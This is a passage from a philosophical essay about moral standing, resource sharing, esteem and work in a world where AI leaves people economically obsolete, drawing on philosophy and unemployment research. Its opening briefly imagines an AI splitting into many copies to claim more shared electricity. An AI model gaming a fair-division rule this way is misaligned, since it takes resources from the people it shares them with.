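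Finally, an AI might be hard to count. Schwitzgebel favours giving each person equal weight, but he imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. Suppose ten people and one such AI share 110 units of electricity equally, ten each. If the AI then splits into a hundred, there are 110 claimants with one unit each, and the ten people's combined share falls from 100 units to ten. A rule that an AI must divide its own share among its copies would prevent this, but it would be hard on copies that went on to live separate lives, since we don't make a child with nine siblings live on a tenth of a share.

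Even a being with higher standing would not be entitled to whatever it wanted. Most people think a human life matters far more than a frog's, but many of them would still condemn someone who drained a pond full of frogs to save himself a short walk. Another commenter under Schwitzgebel's essay imagines a mutation that turns cows into brilliant inventors who plan to change places with us in the food chain. The commenter thinks people would be right to stop the cows, however clever they were. It seems right that people could resist such an attack, but the commenter would also allow them to exterminate the cows.

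### Would keeping people alive be a waste?

Someone could make the charge of wastefulness that Duvenaud fears without disliking people. If the millions of virtual minds that a family's acre could support were happier, wiser and kinder than the family, keeping the family there could look selfish.

Duvenaud doesn't accept this conclusion. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, he says that what is morally deserving ultimately depends on what people value, and that it would be very surprising if the best possible future required everyone alive to die or suffer. If people stayed in charge and came to think that a world full of virtual minds would be wonderful, they could choose to create one. He fears that competition would instead fill the future with beings that pursue growth for its own sake, whether or not anybody thought them worth creating. Wiblin objects that some things may be valuable whatever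 people think of them, so a future that no human endorsed could still be good. This is a fair objection to Duvenaud's view of morality, but a weaker one to his practical advice, because people who were unsure what was valuable would still do well to avoid a choice they couldn't reverse.

The charge also treats minds that don't exist as though they already had a claim to the land. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On that view, nobody has a complaint if a virtual mind is never created, whereas the family would have a serious complaint about losing its home. Utilitarians who want as much happiness in the world as possible disagree. The reply also works only until somebody creates the minds, because they would then have interests of their own and the family would have to share with them.

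Sharing might be easy in a rich enough economy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that benefit from them far more than people do, and 0.01% to people. A utilitarian would regard this as 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. People might also like it almost as much as keeping everything, if the digital minds had made the economy vastly larger. If world output were a thousand times what it is today, 0.01% of it would give eight billion people only about $4 a day each. If it were a million times larger, they would each get about $4,000 a day.

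In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought people could side with humanity against them without making a moral mistake, because caring specially about human beings is part of how we value anything. This argument justifies human resistance, but it wouldn't persuade an AI, which could side with its own kind just as easily.

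People might also have to defend their worth against one another. Duvenaud expects that if everyone lived on a fixed public fund, they would compete for shares of it, because whatever one person got would be lost to the rest. Each group would have a reason to argue that another group's way of life deserved less. He concedes that people could avoid this by campaigning together for a larger fund.

### Esteem and contribution

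A person could have full moral standing and plenty to eat but still feel useless. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), the German philosopher Axel Honneth argues that people learn to value themselves through the way others treat them. Love from family and friends gives them basic confidence, and equal legal rights let them respect themselves as responsible members of society. They also need esteem for their individual contributions to shared goals. Obsolete people could keep the love of their families and, under a good protector, their rights, but they would have difficulty gaining esteem.

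Honneth adds that what societies count as a contribution changes over time. For a long time, raising children and keeping house won women little public esteem because nobody paid them for it. A society without jobs might likewise learn to admire a patient listener or a good neighbour. But the protector couldn't provide esteem by praising everyone equally, because on Honneth's account people are esteemed for something particular about them.

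Paul Gomberg, an American philosopher, thinks the chance to contribute is itself a matter of justice. In *How to Make Opportunity Equal* (2007), he proposes that people share routine work so that everyone has time to learn complex skills and earn esteem by using them. In a hospital, for example, surgeons would do some of the cleaning and cleaners would train for skilled work.

A plan to share necessary work among everyone requires enough of that work. If a town has 2,000 adults and 40,000 hours of necessary work a week, each adult can do 20 hours. If machines take over all but 1,000 hours, each can do only half an hour. The town could switch off some machines to create more work, but everyone would know that the machines could do it. People might still enjoy the work, but it is doubtful that they would win much esteem for it.

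### Losing work, with and without losing income

People without jobs tend to feel worse. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined more than 300 studies and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed working-age men in Germany and found that becoming unemployed reduced their satisfaction with life by far more than the lost income could explain.

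Some of the harm seems to come from falling short of what other people expect. In British data, Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people were less unhappy if their partner was also out of work or unemployment in their region was high. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. This is encouraging, because nobody expects pensioners to look for work, and nobody would expect it of obsolete people either.

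Sharing unemployment with one's neighbours isn't always a comfort, as the Austrian village of Marienthal shows. Its textile factory closed around 1930, leaving about three quarters of its families with nobody in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village and found that people lost track of time and borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had far more time to read. The villagers were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of having no work from those of having no money.

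In an experiment published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and income among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They randomly gave some refugees paid work and others the same amount of money without work, while a comparison group received neither. The workers' psychological well-being improved substantially more than that of the refugees who received only money, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees lived on aid and had few other chances to work, so their position was unusually close to that of economically obsolete people. However, the job also gave them a reason to go out and something to do all day, so the experiment doesn't show whether they valued being useful or would have been just as happy with another regular activity, such as a football league.

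People who receive money without losing the option to work do better. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draw and found that those who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives. But most winners in Sweden keep working, and are free to leave a job they hate or stay in one they like. An earlier study by Cesarini and others found that winners' annual earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, or about $1,000 for someone who won $100,000.

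For *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which also supported the research. The pollsters asked workers whether they would quit their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. A slight majority would quit for 80%, and about 75% would quit for their full salary, but 20% refused even 120%. The proportion who refused was similar among workers with low (21%), middle (18%) and high (22%) incomes, so attachment to work isn't confined to people with well-paid careers.

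Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about work. A third valued purpose, learning or helping society, 26% valued pay and benefits, 23% valued the company of others, and 17% valued status. These figures are less reliable than the answers about quitting, because about 2,000 of the 6,224 workers in the four groups gave two or three motives the same top score. Jacobs placed them with whichever of those motives fewer workers rated that highly. If all of these ties had involved pay and Jacobs had counted them under pay, the pay group could have been as large as 58%.

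The groups did differ on quitting, with 23% of those who valued purpose refusing every offer, compared with 14% of those who valued pay. If they lost their job but had a basic income, 79% of those who valued pay would choose leisure such as hobbies or travel, 57% of those who valued purpose would volunteer or care for someone, and 55% of those who valued status would look for other paid work or start a business.

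These answers suggest most people's self-respect doesn't depend on keeping their present job. They can't show how people would feel if nobody had a job to offer, because each person imagined giving up work while the rest of the economy carried on. The would-be entrepreneurs assumed they would have customers, and the volunteers assumed somebody would need their help. Jacobs also warns that the online sample in India, where 29% refused every offer, mostly reached educated people in cities.

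### A good life with nothing that needs doing

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people could live well without being useful. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them and that we should welcome the end of work, provided everyone has an income. He worries more about what automation does outside work. If machines make all the scientific discoveries and solve all the moral problems, people can enjoy the results but can't take credit for them. They might become passive and stop thinking of themselves as people who do things.

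Danaher answers that people could achieve things in games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's idea that playing a game means choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make it harder because she wants to play. A machine that putts perfectly doesn't spoil her game, any more than a car spoils a marathon. The example of chess supports Danaher's view, since millions of people still play it although computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997. His definition of "game" includes crafts and other pursuits that people value for the skill they demand.

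Honneth could answer that chess players win esteem from one another, and that most of them also have jobs, families and other reasons to feel needed. Someone who is bad at every game might find a world of games as discouraging as unemployment. But he could choose from far more pursuits than there are kinds of jobs, and he wouldn't go hungry if he lost.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes a world in which people have no economic use from a more extreme one in which there is almost nothing they have a practical reason to do. In the second world, a pill keeps people fit without exercise, and a machine can teach and comfort a child better than its parents can. A father who insisted on putting his son to bed might wonder whether he was doing it for the boy or for himself.

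Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be very good. People could feel great pleasure, have rich experiences of art and nature, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals, such as climbing a mountain without help from machines. The studies of unemployed people are weak evidence against this, because he supposes that technology could also remove boredom and sadness. They are relevant to the years before anyone had such technology, when people might have lost their work but would still have ordinary feelings.

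Some real purposes might survive even then, because people can care who does a thing as well as how well it is done. A bride may want her father to give a speech at her wedding even though a machine could write and deliver a funnier one. She wants to hear it from him, so a machine can't take his place, and she needs him even if no employer ever does.
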